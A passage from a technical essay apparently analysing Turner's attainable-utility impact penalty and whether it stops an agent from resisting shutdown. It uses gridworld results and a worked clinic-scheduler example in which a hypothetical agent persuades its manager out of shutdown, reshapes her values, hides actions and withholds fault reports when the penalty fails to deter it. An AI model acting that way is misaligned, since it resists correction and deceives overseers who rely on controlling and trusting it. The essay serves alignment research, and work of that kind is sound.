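Krakovna replied that Shah's result depends on using the agent's previous situation as the baseline. In her example, one passenger on a crowded bus steps on someone's foot and another steals that person's wallet. Comparing the victim's situation with how it was before the journey combines the two harms. To find the first passenger's contribution, one has to compare it with what would have happened if that passenger had done nothing, in which case the wallet would still be gone. A penalty should measure the agent's own contribution, so she considered inaction the natural baseline. Shah said she had convinced him to give less weight to the intuitions behind his argument.

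Krakovna's reply works when the shutdown is due after this step, because doing nothing then leads to shutdown, but it doesn't settle how long the inaction should last. Shah described rollouts as comparing the agent's real expectations with "dumber" ones, such as those of an agent that will do nothing for some number of steps before acting optimally. He worried that this ignores part of what the agent understands about its environment, so how well it works would depend heavily on the environment. In the clinic, a two-step rollout works only if the manager acts within two steps.

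### Turner's theorem on accepting shutdown

Theorem 3 in Turner's 2018 post is a formal result about when AUP makes an agent accept shutdown. It scales the penalty differently from equation 5. Every goal has a utility between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and calls its penalty the ImpactUnit. The agent has a budget of N ImpactUnits, and the penalty for any other action is divided by N × ImpactUnit.

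The theorem concerns an agent for which avoiding shutdown is strictly the best action by the standard of its original goal. Let U be the additional utility, after penalties, that it expects to achieve if nobody disables it. The agent accepts shutdown whenever

U < Penalty(avoiding shutdown) / (N × ImpactUnit)

Since no utility can exceed 1, every agent accepts shutdown once the right-hand side is above 1. This follows because an action with a scaled penalty above 1 has a negative total, while doing nothing has no penalty and a total of at least 0.

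The theorem assumes a nonzero ImpactUnit and doesn't show that the penalty for avoiding shutdown will be large enough. Turner expected the scaled penalty to be far above 1 in almost all cases if designers chose a conservative budget, but he didn't prove this.

He illustrated the theorem with an agent that can stand on one of three squares and believes that a human is 95% likely to try to shut it down. The penalty averages the change in attainable utility over three goals, one for each square. In the 95% of cases where the human tries, disabling the switch raises all three utilities from 0 to 1, so the penalty is 0.95. With N = 1 and an ImpactUnit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone, even when staying on is necessary to reach the square it wants. This version of AUP also penalizes the agent for switching itself off, because it would lose all three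 goals in the 5% of cases where the human would have left it running. The scaled penalty for doing so is 0.1.

In another of Turner's examples, the agent is at first 99.9% sure that nobody will shut it down, and then sees the human prepare the switch. The no-op would now lead to shutdown, so disabling the switch carries the large penalty from then on, however unlikely shutdown seemed before.

The theorem covers anything that might disable the agent, including a manager who is about to end its contract, not just designated off switches. Suppose a running agent could attain a utility of 1 for every goal that the penalty measures, and could persuade the manager with probability 0.8. The penalty for persuasion is 0.8, or 1.6 after the same scaling, so the agent stays silent. But if the designers raise N to 4, the scaled penalty falls to 0.4, and the theorem guarantees silence only if the agent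 has less than 0.4 to gain. Turner proposed starting with a small N and raising it until the agent becomes useful. The agent might become useful only once N is large enough to allow persuasion, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

Persuasion usually takes more than one remark, so an agent might try to avoid the penalty by spreading its case over a long conversation. Turner argued that dividing an action into smaller ones can't lower the total penalty. If each of two remarks raises the agent's chance of survival by 0.4, and the rollouts reach past the shutdown, the two gains of 4 add up to the same total as a single gain of 8. But with the one-step comparison, remarks made well before the shutdown may produce no measured gain.

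### The off-switch experiments

Turner tested AUP on shutdown in two closely related gridworlds. In the first, Survival Incentive, from the 2018 post, an agent has to reach a goal square but shuts down after two turns unless it disables its off switch. The designers want it to leave the switch alone. The penalty measured the agent's ability to reach each possible arrangement of the board. An AUP agent that planned ahead with access to the simulator left the switch alone. A version that learned its values by trial and error failed because its method couldn't compare the results of waiting for more than one step.

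Turner and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 in a level called Correction. A yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown and turns red when shutdown happens. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, but it must disable the switch to get there, so the best outcome is to leave the level unfinished. The researchers deducted 2 from the agent's performance score if it disabled the switch, but the agent never saw this deduction.

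Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary rewards. The agent learned its attainable utility for each over 6,000 episodes, acting randomly for the first 4,000 and then choosing a random action 20% of the time. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. Most agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level and used rollouts that ended at the ninth step. The exceptions were the standard agent, which had no penalty, and "model-free AUP", which had no model and used the one-step comparison.

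| Agent | Left the switch alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | Yes | Inaction leads to shutdown, so disabling the switch is a large gain |
| AUP with an inaction baseline | Yes | Inaction from the start also leads to shutdown |
| Model-free AUP | No | After one step of inaction, the agent could still disable the switch |
| AUP with a starting-state baseline | No | In the starting state, the agent could still disable the switch |
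| AUP that penalizes only losses | No | Avoiding shutdown is a gain |
| Relative reachability | No | It also penalizes only losses |
| Standard agent | No | It has no penalty |

Model-free AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and only because it no longer attempted the task. The length of the rollouts made little difference if they were long enough to include the relevant events.

The results support the analysis of delayed effects, since the agents that failed did so for the reasons the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence of how strong the penalty is. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for ending the level cuts the net reward for reaching the goal by roughly two thirds, to about 0.33, so even a moderate penalty for disabling the switch is enough to stop the agent.

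In 2020, Turner tested equation 5 on the same level. Model-free AUP with auxiliary rewards had disabled the switch and finished the level at any λ up to 1. An agent using equation 5 did so only when λ was 0.125 or lower, even though equation 5 also uses a one-step comparison. This improvement is less impressive than it looks because, according to Turner, the penalty came from following the best policy for the agent's goal at every step before it reached the goal.

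According to Shah's algebra, every step along the best path in a level like this one has the same penalty, λ/γ, so disabling the switch is penalized no more than an ordinary step towards the goal. When λ is 0.125, about eight steps would cancel a reward of 1, which matches the threshold Turner found. If that is the explanation, an agent with a higher λ would also refuse to walk the same distance in a level with no off switch. The check therefore doesn't show that equation 5 specifically penalizes attempts to avoid shutdown.

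Both gridworlds involve disabling a switch rather than persuading a person. The shutdown follows a fixed timetable, and touching the switch always disables it. A manager is harder to predict, but an agent that misjudges her doesn't necessarily escape the penalty. If it underestimates how likely she is to shut it down, it underestimates both the benefit of persuading her and the penalty, so the threshold for λ stays about the same.

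A more serious problem arises if the agent plans with one model and calculates its penalty with another. Suppose the agent has learned that the manager responds to stories about urgent appointments, but its penalty rollouts run in a simulator where she always carries out a planned shutdown. The simulator predicts shutdown whether the agent speaks or stays silent, so the penalty for persuasion is zero even though the agent expects it to work.

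## Testing the penalty on changes to the overseer's values

Talking the manager out of an imminent shutdown carries a large penalty because a running agent is worth 10 and a stopped one is worth 0. Changing what she values may make no such difference to the agent. This depends on how her values affect what the agent can achieve, and in the worked example only some kinds of change make a difference. The penalty is again equation 5 without its denominator unless stated otherwise.

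### Where the overseer's values enter the penalty

Divide the state of the world into two parts. Let *h* stand for what the manager values, and *w* for everything else, including the agent, the booking system and the clinic's money. The own-reward penalty for an action *a* is then

Penalty = λ · max(0, E[V\*(w′, h′) after *a*] − E[V\*(w′, h′) after ∅])

The manager's values appear only inside V\*, the agent's attainable utility for its own goal. Suppose an action changes only her values, from h₁ to h₂. The next state is worth V\*(w′, h₂) after the action and V\*(w′, h₁) after the no-op. If those two numbers are equal, the penalty is zero. The formula doesn't measure how much the manager has lost as judged by her original values, h₁.

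The two numbers are always equal if the agent's reward doesn't depend on *h* and *h* doesn't affect how the rest of the world responds to the agent. We can show this by calculating V\* one step at a time. With one step left, the agent can attain the largest reward available, which doesn't depend on *h*. With two steps left, it can attain the largest sum of a reward and the discounted value of the next state, and *h* affects neither. The same reasoning applies to each additional step, so V\* doesn't depend on *h*.

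The numbers can also match by coincidence. The manager's new values might make her slightly more likely to switch the agent off and slightly more likely to buy it another telephone line, so the two effects cancel. An own-reward penalty misses both effects because it measures the agent's prospects with a single number. A penalty based on several auxiliary rewards compares several numbers, so such a coincidence is less likely. But adding more auxiliary rewards doesn't help if none of them depends on the manager's values and she treats the agent exactly as she did before.

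Turner designed the measure not to depend on human values, and his argument for its robustness covers only effects that can be judged without them. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he considered actions that are "objectively impactful", meaning that the judgement doesn't rest on complicated ideas about what is valuable. He reasoned that such an action would matter for many different goals, so the penalty should be substantial. Turning the planet into paperclips is one example. But if a manager stops caring whether patients have time to talk, that is a serious loss only to someone who values that time, so Turner's argument gives no reason to expect a penalty for causing the change.

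On AXRP, Turner argued for using a robot's abilities as a stand-in for a person's. If people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how far the value of the people's true goal can fall. This assumes that the robot's attainable utility reflects that of the people, which Turner said "isn't always true", since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person.

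That argument has another gap when the scheduler changes the manager's preferences. She can still correct the scheduler, and it can still book long consultations if she asks for them. Both of Turner's conditions hold, but she no longer wants to correct it.

### A change that makes no difference to the agent

Suppose the clinic gives the scheduler a reward of 1 for each step of work, however long the appointments are. Its reports gradually lead the manager to stop caring about long consultations. She is no more or less likely to switch it off, and she gives it no new resources. Its next state is worth 10 whether it sends a slanted report or does nothing:

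Penalty = λ × (10 − 10) = 0

The penalty would still be zero if λ were 1,000. Using rollouts also leaves it at zero, because both courses of events lead to a state worth 10. Dividing by the denominator in equation 5 doesn't change this, since zero divided by any nonzero number is zero.

The agent also gains nothing from the manager's new values. A slanted report and a balanced one both give it a total of 10, so any change in her values is a side effect of how it happens to write. A very small advantage can then determine which kind of report it sends. If slanted reports take less computing time and let the agent earn an extra 0.01 per step, its total rises to 10.1, and it sends a slanted report every time. The penalty stays at zero because the same saving will be available at the next step if the agent does nothing now.

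The lack of a motive limits the harm in one way. If a nurse's complaints begin to bring the manager back to her old view, the scheduler has no reason to interfere, whereas an agent that benefited from her new values would have one.

Turner suggested in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that AUP would make agents sensitive to approval. If designers committed to leaving an agent running until they saw it behave badly, the agent would have a reason to avoid behaviour they disliked. In the clinic, this could work even without a penalty. If there were a 5% chance that the manager would notice the slant during this step and switch the scheduler off, the agent would lose about 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average by sending the report, far more than the 0.01 it saves.

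But the approval incentive depends on the manager objecting when she finds out, and she may not object if the reports have already changed her values. A nurse or board member who never reads the reports would be a better check, provided that person could have the scheduler switched off.

Turner also proposed a test called intent verification. In its simplest form, it heavily penalizes any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. This would rule out a message whose only effect was to change the manager's values, but not a slanted report that also helped the scheduler do its job, because the report as a whole would pass the test.

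### A change that raises the reward immediately

Now suppose the clinic rewards the scheduler for satisfying whatever the manager currently wants. The scheduler can earn 1 per step while she wants long consultations, but it could earn 1.5 if she wanted speed, which is easier to deliver.

*Optimisation in manipulating humans* argues that telling an AI to satisfy human preferences may in effect tell it to maximize any goal that the person agrees to. The AI then has an incentive to get the person to agree to whichever goal it can most easily score highly on. So the scheduler has an incentive to make the manager value speed, even though nobody has asked it to change her mind.

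Suppose it can change her values in a single step while it works, and the higher reward starts immediately. Its total rises from 10 to 15. To find the penalty, compare the next states:

- After reshaping her values: 15
- After the no-op: 15, because the agent can reshape them at the next step instead
- Penalty: λ × (15 − 15) = 0

By waiting, the agent would lose only the current step's reward, which equation 5 leaves out so that ordinary work isn't penalized. A longer rollout gives the same result. After nine steps of doing nothing, the agent can still change the manager's values on the tenth, so its situation is still worth 15. The agent therefore has a motive worth 5 to change the manager's values and faces no penalty, whatever the value of λ.

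Designers could include the immediate reward in the comparison again, but the penalty still wouldn't distinguish manipulation from useful work. If the agent works without changing the manager's values, it earns 1 more than it would by doing nothing, so the penalty is λ. If it changes her values, it earns 1.5 more, so the penalty is 1.5λ. The penalty per unit of added reward is λ in both cases, so both are worthwhile when λ is below 1 and neither is when λ is above 1.

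The zero penalty depends on the agent still being able to change the manager's values later. Suppose the manager is rewriting the clinic's priorities today and won't reconsider them afterwards. If the agent does nothing, its next state is worth only 10, so changing her values carries a penalty of 5λ. The benefit is 5, so changing them stops being worthwhile once λ is above 1.

The penalty also depends on the timing of the reward. If the opportunity stays open but the new values affect the reward only from the next step, the no-op leads to a state worth 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. The penalty is then 0.5λ and the benefit is 4.5, so reshaping remains worthwhile until λ reaches 9. The one-step delay produces a penalty even though the manager ends up with the same values either way.

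### A change that makes shutdown less likely

The scheduler again earns a fixed reward of 1 per step of work. The manager values conversation with patients, and the scheduler sometimes cuts appointments short. At the end of every step, there is a 0.01 chance that this bothers her enough to switch it off. The scheduler can change her values in any single step while it works. In this example, the attempt always succeeds, and she never switches the scheduler off afterward.

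If the agent never changes her values, its total value V satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × V

which gives V = 1 / 0.109, or about 9.17. If it changes them now, its total is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The benefit is about 0.83.

The one-step penalty is much smaller. After reshaping, the next state is worth 10. After a no-op, the agent has a 0.99 chance of still running and could then reshape her values, so the next state is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The penalty is therefore 0.1λ, and reshaping remains worthwhile until λ is about 8.3, whereas last-minute persuasion stops being worthwhile at λ = 0.9.

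The difference arises because the benefit includes protection from shutdown at every future step, whereas the one-step penalty includes the risk from only one step of delay. For a general chance *p* of shutdown at each step, the calculation becomes:

- Benefit: 9p / (0.1 + 0.9p)
- Penalty: 10pλ
- Highest λ at which reshaping is worthwhile: 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9p)

With *p* = 1, shutdown is certain at the end of this step, and the threshold is 0.9, the same as for last-minute persuasion. The threshold rises to 1.6 when *p* is 0.5 and to 4.7 when *p* is 0.1, and it approaches 9 as *p* approaches zero. The calculation has no term for values. If the scheduler instead persuaded the manager to make the single decision to stop checking its work, and this removed the same 0.01 risk, the threshold would also be 8.3.

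A longer rollout includes more of the risk. If the agent reshapes the overseer's values and then does nothing until nine steps have passed, it is still running and its situation is worth 10. If it does nothing throughout, its chance of surviving all nine steps is 0.99⁹, or about 0.914, so its situation is worth 9.14. The penalty rises to about 0.86λ, and the threshold falls to about 0.95. With a ten-step rollout, the threshold is 0.86, slightly below the one for last-minute persuasion.

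The table compares this change of values with an attempt to talk the overseer out of a shutdown due after the current step. The attempt has a 0.8 chance of success. The last two rows include equation 5's denominator, the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step, which is 8.2 for persuasion and 1.09 for the change of values.

| Form of the penalty | Penalty for persuasion | Persuasion pays until λ is about | Penalty for reshaping | Reshaping pays until λ is about |
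|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step comparison | 8λ | 0.9 | 0.10λ | 8.3 |
| Nine-step rollout | 8λ | 0.9 | 0.86λ | 0.95 |
| One-step comparison with denominator (equation 5) | 0.98λ | 7.4 | 0.09λ | 9.0 |
| Nine-step rollout with denominator | 0.98λ | 7.4 | 0.79λ | 1.04 |

Equation 5 brings the two one-step thresholds close together, but mostly by weakening the penalty for persuasion. With its denominator, the threshold for reshaping is 9 for every value of *p*. The threshold for last-minute persuasion is 7.4 here only because the agent might fail, and it would also be 9 if persuasion were certain to work.

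A designer may not be able to choose a λ above all of these thresholds. In the storm example, where the agent could switch to a battery before a likely power cut, the switch was worthwhile only when λ was below about 0.57. Without the denominator, any λ low enough for the scheduler to take such precautions also leaves both persuasion and reshaping worthwhile. This is true with both rollouts and the one-step comparison.

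The threshold of 8.3 applies to an agent that can change the manager's values in one step. If the agent needs several reports instead, and her values don't change until the last one, leaving out any report would delay the change by a step, so each report carries a penalty for that delay. With *n* reports, the threshold is 8.3 divided by *n*. Ten reports therefore stop being worthwhile when λ is above 0.83, even with the one-step comparison. An agent persuasive enough to change someone's values quickly avoids most of this penalty.

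Turner predicted in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that AUP agents would "take great care not to change the likelihood we shut them down". This is more plausible for the version in that post, which looks beyond a single step, than for a one-step comparison. But Turner noted that most actions will slightly alter the chance of shutdown in the long term, and he listed the resulting noise in the penalty as an open problem. A scheduler that does its job well also makes the manager less likely to switch it off, so a long rollout penalizes it for earning her confidence as well as for changing her values.

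### A change that brings resources or loyalty

Some changes to the overseer's values give the agent something it couldn't get otherwise. Suppose the manager is deciding today how to organize the clinic next year. The scheduler leads her to value efficient administration above everything else, and she puts it in charge of a second clinic's appointments. Its reward doubles to 2 per step from the next step on. If the scheduler does nothing today, the plan becomes final and it loses the chance to get the second clinic.

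- Expected value of the next state after reshaping: 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20
- Expected value of the next state after the no-op: 10
- Penalty: λ × (20 − 10) = 10λ

The benefit is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so reshaping is worthwhile only when λ is below 0.9. This is the same threshold as for talking the manager out of a shutdown due after this step, even though here the agent has changed what she values. As in the other examples, the penalty is smaller if the opportunity stays open. If the agent could make the same change tomorrow, doing nothing today would lead to a state worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so the penalty would be only λ and the threshold would rise to 9.

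Loyalty can have the same effect as resources. Suppose the clinic's board will remove the scheduler at the end of this step unless the manager objects. The scheduler gets her to value its survival for its own sake, so she objects and the board keeps it. The next state is worth 10 with her loyalty and 0 without it, which again gives a penalty of 10λ and a threshold of 0.9.

The choice of goal still matters. A survival reward would register the manager's loyalty but not the second clinic, since managing more appointments doesn't help the agent stay on. A manager might also become willing to spend money only on scheduling. The agent's ability to achieve its own goal would then rise sharply, while most auxiliary goals would be no easier to achieve.

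Influence on a decision can also go unpenalized. Suppose the scheduler persuades the manager to cancel a nurse's holiday, and this changes neither the scheduler's reward nor its chance of survival. The penalty is zero, as it is when the manager stops caring about long consultations. The table lists these examples together, using the one-step comparison.

| What the agent changes | The agent's measured prospects rise | The agent's measured prospects stay the same |
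|---|---|---|
| A decision | The manager cancels a shutdown due after this step: 8λ | The manager cancels a nurse's holiday: 0 |
| A value | The manager puts efficiency first and gives the agent a second clinic: 10λ | The manager stops caring about long consultations: 0 |

The penalty therefore depends on whether the influence raises the agent's measured prospects compared with the no-op, not on whether the agent has changed the overseer's decision or values.

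AUP can penalize a change in the manager's values under one reward but not another. When the scheduler received a reward of 1 per step regardless of appointment length, the manager's loss of interest in long consultations didn't affect that reward. If the clinic instead rewarded it for each appointment it booked, shorter consultations would bring in more reward. The scheduler would then have a motive to change the manager's values and, depending on timing, a penalty for doing so. Someone assessing an AUP agent needs to know how its reward depends on the overseer, because the agent's messages to her may look the same under either reward.

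### Auxiliary goals that depend on the overseer's mind

A designer could try to cover more kinds of reshaping by choosing auxiliary goals that depend directly on what the manager values. Turner expected near-term agents to need auxiliary goals related to the things they should be careful about, which for the scheduler would include the manager's values. For a robot on a factory floor, he suggested goals moderately related to cleaning and stacking pallets.

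One such goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the manager valuing long consultations, and another gives 1 for every step that begins with her valuing speed. She currently values long consultations, and the agent can change this in one step. The penalty is now λ times the sum of the sizes of all gains and losses in the two attainable utilities, without scaling.

| Situation at the next step | Attainable utility for "she values long consultations" | Attainable utility for "she values speed" | Penalty |
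|---|---|---|---|
| After the no-op | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| After reshaping that the agent can't undo | 0 | 10 | 11λ |
| After reshaping that the agent can undo in one step | 9 | 10 | 2λ |

The value after the no-op is 9 because the agent can change her values and collect the reward for speed from the following step onwards. If it makes the change and can't undo it, its attainable utility for long consultations drops from 10 to 0. The penalty is large even though the change doesn't affect the agent's survival or its assigned task. Counting losses as well as gains matters here, because a penalty on gains alone would be λ in both rows for reshaping.

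If the agent can change the manager's values back, it can keep most of its attainable utility for the original goal, even if it never intends to change them back. If restoring her old values would take five steps, that attainable utility falls only to 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. If it would take twenty steps, it falls to about 1.2. The penalty therefore gets smaller as the agent gets better at changing her mind. A longer rollout doesn't prevent this, because the agent could still change her values back after nine steps of inaction.

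This follows from an implication of AUP that Turner welcomed, which is that the size of an impact and its irreversibility turn out to be "one and the same". But a change to someone's values can have a large impact and still be easy for the agent to reverse. The manager might spend thirty years prioritizing speed at the clinic, even though the agent could easily have reversed the change at any time.

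Turner considered an extreme case of reversibility, the Omni Test, in which an agent suddenly controls every particle in the universe. An impact measure passes if it assigns a high impact whenever the agent has a large influence on the future. Such an agent could undo anything, so none of its actions would change what it could attain. Turner's 2018 version still passes because of a separate rule. If the small reference action, such as making one paperclip, has no measured impact, the agent receives a penalty of 1.01, more than it could gain from any goal, for doing anything except the no-op. Turner described this result as trivial and unrepresentative of how the agent would normally behave.

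The rule wouldn't help with an agent that had complete control over the manager's mind but ordinary physical abilities. Making a paperclip would still use a little energy that the agent couldn't recover, so the reference action would have a measurable impact and the rule wouldn't apply. The agent could change the manager's values back and forth and receive only small penalties for the time each change took.

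Randomly generated goals are also a poor way to detect a change in one person's values. Suppose there are 20 possible states, and each goal gives every state a random value between 0 and 1. The manager values long consultations in 10 of the states and speed in the other 10, and the agent can quickly reach any state still open to it and stay there. On average, the best of 20 random values is 20/21, or about 0.95, and the best of 10 is 10/11, or about 0.91. A permanent change to the manager's values therefore removes half of the states but lowers the agent's average attainable utility only from about 9.5 to 9.1, whereas shutdown lowers it to 0.

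With 2,000 states, changing her values would cause a loss of only about 0.005, because the remaining 1,000 states would almost always include one nearly as good as the best one lost. This fits Turner's theory of why AUP seems to work for advanced agents. He suspected that the content of the auxiliary goals didn't matter much, and that they all depended on power. An agent's ability to achieve random goals changes a lot when it gains or loses power, but much less when the manager's values change, because those values are only one detail among many.

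The designer therefore has to choose auxiliary goals that refer specifically to the manager's values. This gives up part of what Turner wanted from the method, because he had criticized relative reachability for needing a sensible representation of the world, and these goals need a representation of what the manager values. The scheduler can observe only what she says and does. If its goals refer to her statements, it could change her values without any measured loss as long as it could still get her to say the same things. Even accurate goals would measure how well the scheduler could bring about particular values in her, rather than how much she had lost.

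Goals about the manager's mind can also discourage the agent from repairing its own mistakes. On AXRP, Filan described an example from Krakovna's work in which an agent opens the door of a house on a windy day. If the agent then does nothing, the wind will break a vase. Closing the door would save the vase, but under the stepwise baseline this is a departure from what would otherwise happen, so the agent has a reason to leave the door open.

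In the clinic, suppose the scheduler installs a display of waiting times on the manager's screen. If the display stays up for another step, she will permanently come to value speed. The one-step penalty for installing it is zero, since the scheduler can still remove it in time and both attainable utilities are the same as after a no-op. But at the next step, doing nothing would let her values change, so the scheduler would receive a penalty of 11λ for removing the display and preserving them. A two-step rollout would apply the 11λ penalty when the scheduler installed the display, but it wouldn't eliminate the later penalty for removing it.

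Turner told Filan that the stepwise baseline doesn't distinguish between a person responding to what the agent has done and the wind blowing through a door. He wanted the agent to leave the person's response alone and prevent damage from the wind, but he didn't yet know of a cleaner way to separate the two cases. The manager's change of mind is even harder to classify because it is both her own response and damage the agent caused.

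## Checking whether the penalty gives a reason to manipulate

An agent that can change its overseer's values without a penalty still needs a motive to do so. In the examples so far, the motive came from the agent's task or from the value of staying on. The penalty can also create a motive, because an agent does better when its penalties are small, and it can keep them small by controlling how people react to what it does.

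### Approval incentives

Turner saw the approval incentive (an agent's reason to avoid conduct that would get it shut down) mainly as an advantage. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he predicted that an AUP agent would cause small harms only if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. He also expected it to show "a limited degree of value awareness" without being taught human values.

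Suppose the clinic manager has no plans to switch the scheduler off, so a no-op leads to a state worth 10. The scheduler is considering an action with a 0.4 chance of making her switch it off at the end of this step. The action would reduce its expected reward by 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6. If the penalty counts losses as well as gains, the action also incurs a penalty of λ × |6 − 10| = 4λ. With λ at 1, the total deterrent is 7.6. If the penalty counts only gains, the deterrent is 3.6.

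The 0.4 chance of shutdown might combine a 0.5 chance that the manager notices the action and a 0.8 chance that she objects if she notices. The scheduler can lower the chance of shutdown by dropping the action, making it harder to notice, or making her less likely to object. Halving either chance halves the penalty to 2λ. The formula contains only the overall chance of shutdown, so hiding the action or changing the manager's mind about it reduces the penalty just as better conduct would.

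A penalty on losses also discourages an agent from volunteering information. Suppose the scheduler discovers a fault in itself, and telling the manager would raise the chance of shutdown from 0 to 0.3. Telling her would reduce its expected reward by 2.7 and add a penalty of 3λ. Soares and colleagues included reporting broken safety measures in their definition of corrigibility, so here the penalty works against corrigibility. A reader of Turner's proposal raised a similar case about natural disasters. If people would prevent a disaster only after a warning, an AUP agent has a reason not to warn them, because the warning would change what happens.

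Another reader asked whether an agent could threaten people into leaving it on. Turner replied that the 2018 version assesses each action as if the agent then stopped acting, which gives people a chance to respond. A threat isn't credible if the agent will do nothing further. But a change to the manager's values lasts while the agent is idle, so giving her time to respond makes no difference if she no longer minds what it did.

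### Concealment and advance offsetting

Turner listed several tactics that game the penalty, two of which concern people's reactions. In "ex ante offsetting", the agent expects people to respond to its plan in a way that would incur a large penalty, so it takes earlier steps to weaken the response. In concealment, it hides the plan from them. Turner acknowledged that impact measures "implicitly incentivize mitigating the penalty".

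His 2018 version rules out offsetting after the event. Each penalty is an absolute value, so a later action can add to the total but never reduce it. The stepwise baseline also helps prevent this kind of offsetting. In the gridworld tests in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), standard AUP agents, which use this baseline, left the rescued vase alone, while those with an inaction baseline put it back on the conveyor belt. But advance offsetting changes a later penalty before the agent incurs it, so neither the absolute value nor the stepwise baseline prevents it.

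Other impact penalties can also give an agent a reason to manipulate people. Arbital's *Low impact*, a reference page on AI systems meant to avoid large side effects, describes an AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had done nothing. It also describes an AI that paints cars pink and then obscures people's vision so that they don't notice. These examples concern measures that compare whole states of the world. AUP compares only the agent's prospects, so an AUP agent has a reason to cancel only the reactions that affect those prospects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces attainable utilities with overseers' scores, so an agent that could make the overseers score its action the same as the baseline action would incur no penalty.

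Some advance offsetting is harmless. The scheduler might tell the manager that an update will close the booking system for ten minutes, so that she doesn't switch the scheduler off in alarm. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, argue that some short-term offsetting is desirable, since a robot that opens a door on its way to fetch groceries should close it afterwards. A rule against all offsetting would also prevent this.

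### A plan the overseer would stop

Suppose the scheduler can get a reward of 16, in this step only, by cancelling every long consultation and filling the gaps with short appointments. If it does this openly, the manager will switch it off at the end of the step. It could instead spend part of the step making her indifferent to long consultations so that she leaves it on, but this would cut its reward for the step from 16 to 4. If it does nothing, its next state is worth 10.

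The table gives the total value of each plan when the penalty counts losses as well as gains.

| Plan | Penalty | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cancel consultations openly | 10λ | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| Cancel consultations and make the manager indifferent | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Without a penalty, the scheduler cancels the consultations openly and the manager switches it off. When λ is above 0.3, the scheduler changes her values instead. The penalty therefore causes the manipulation, and raising λ further can't prevent it because the manipulative plan never incurs a penalty.

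Even without a penalty, the manager's indifference is worth 9 to the scheduler, because it can then keep working. The penalty on the open plan raises that value by 10λ, so the scheduler will give up as much as 9 + 10λ in reward to make her indifferent. In this example it has to give up 12, which is too much when λ is 0 but worthwhile when λ is 0.5.

In the earlier case, talking the manager out of an imminent shutdown carried a penalty of 8λ. Doing nothing would have led to shutdown, so staying on was a gain. Here, the manager would switch the scheduler off only in response to the scheduler's plan. Preventing that response restores the scheduler's prospects to what they would have been after a no-op.

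The result can change if the scheduler influences her a step earlier. Suppose the chance to earn 16 comes at the next step, and the scheduler can give up this step's work to make her indifferent now. It could then cancel the consultations and stay on, which is worth 16 + 9 = 25, compared with 16 after a no-op. The own-reward penalty for influencing her now is 9λ, the same as the discounted penalty for cancelling openly at the next step, so the penalty gives no extra reason to influence her early. But once λ is above about 1.1, the scheduler does better to wait and change her values in the same step as it cancels the consultations, which still carries no penalty.

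A survival reward misses the advance influence completely. After a no-op, the scheduler could survive just as well by leaving the consultations alone, so making the manager indifferent doesn't increase the scheduler's measured ability to survive.

### Counting only gains

If the penalty counts only gains, it gives the scheduler no extra reason to manipulate the manager in the original example. Cancelling the consultations openly lowers the scheduler's prospects from 10 to 0, which isn't a gain, and making the manager indifferent leaves them at 10. Neither plan incurs a penalty, with or without equation 5's denominator. The scheduler cancels the consultations openly at every λ because it would lose 12 by manipulating her. If it would lose only 2, it would manipulate her at every λ to gain the 9 from staying on.

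Even this form of the penalty can give an agent a reason to manipulate in other situations. Arbital points out that an AI working on a series of tasks may influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks. Suppose the scheduler has to keep its appointment list consistent with a hospital's, and each step it fails to do so lowers the value of its next state by 0.2. Doing the job leads to a state worth 10 and a no-op leads to one worth 9.8, so the job incurs a penalty of 0.2λ at every step. Answering the telephone would earn the same reward without this penalty.

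If the scheduler gets the manager to prefer having it on the telephone, it avoids a penalty of 0.2λ at every later step, for a total benefit of 0.9 × 0.2λ × 10 = 1.8λ. Its attainable utility is 10 in both jobs because attainable utility doesn't include penalties, so influencing her during its usual job adds nothing to the penalty for that step. Without the penalty, the scheduler would have no reason to influence which job she gives it.

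Other methods that protect shutdown can also leave a motive to manipulate. Utility indifference adjusts an agent's rewards so that it neither gains nor loses when people ask it to shut down. *Human Control* (2023) gives an example in which a human operator is equally likely to want the agent off or on. The agent obeys whatever instruction it receives, but it also manipulates the operator, because manipulation brings it more reward when the operator lets it continue. An operator who wants a shutdown therefore sometimes fails to ask for one. The operator's average result is −1/4, which is no better than if the agent had shut down.

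### Intent verification

Turner's remedy for these tactics was intent verification, which penalizes actions that don't serve the agent's original goal better than doing nothing. He reasoned that an agent simply pursuing its goal would take only steps that advanced that goal. A step that served only to reduce the penalty would fail the test.

The test works on the scheduler that seeks an easier job. A message encouraging the manager to put the scheduler on the telephone doesn't help the scheduler earn more reward, so the test blocks the message if sending it is a separate action.

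The test works less well when the scheduler cancels the long consultations. If the whole step counts as one action, cancelling them and making the manager indifferent is worth 13 for the scheduler's original goal, while doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the manipulative plan passes. Turner anticipated this difficulty, since an agent could include offsetting in a broad action that was useful overall, such as going to the store and buying food.

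For such cases he suggested considering only the best action for the original goal, or perhaps also the nearly best ones, and stopping when the plan's impact becomes too large. In the example, the best action is to cancel the consultations openly, which is worth 16 before the penalty, so the strict version of the rule excludes the manipulative plan. With λ at 1, cancelling openly is worth only 6 after the penalty, so the scheduler does nothing, which is worth 9.

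The strict rule also excludes ordinary work, which isn't the best action for the original goal either. Turner thought even the simpler test might be too strict, but he preferred that to a test that was too lax. If designers relax the rule to allow actions that are nearly the best, they have to decide whether 13 is close enough to 16.

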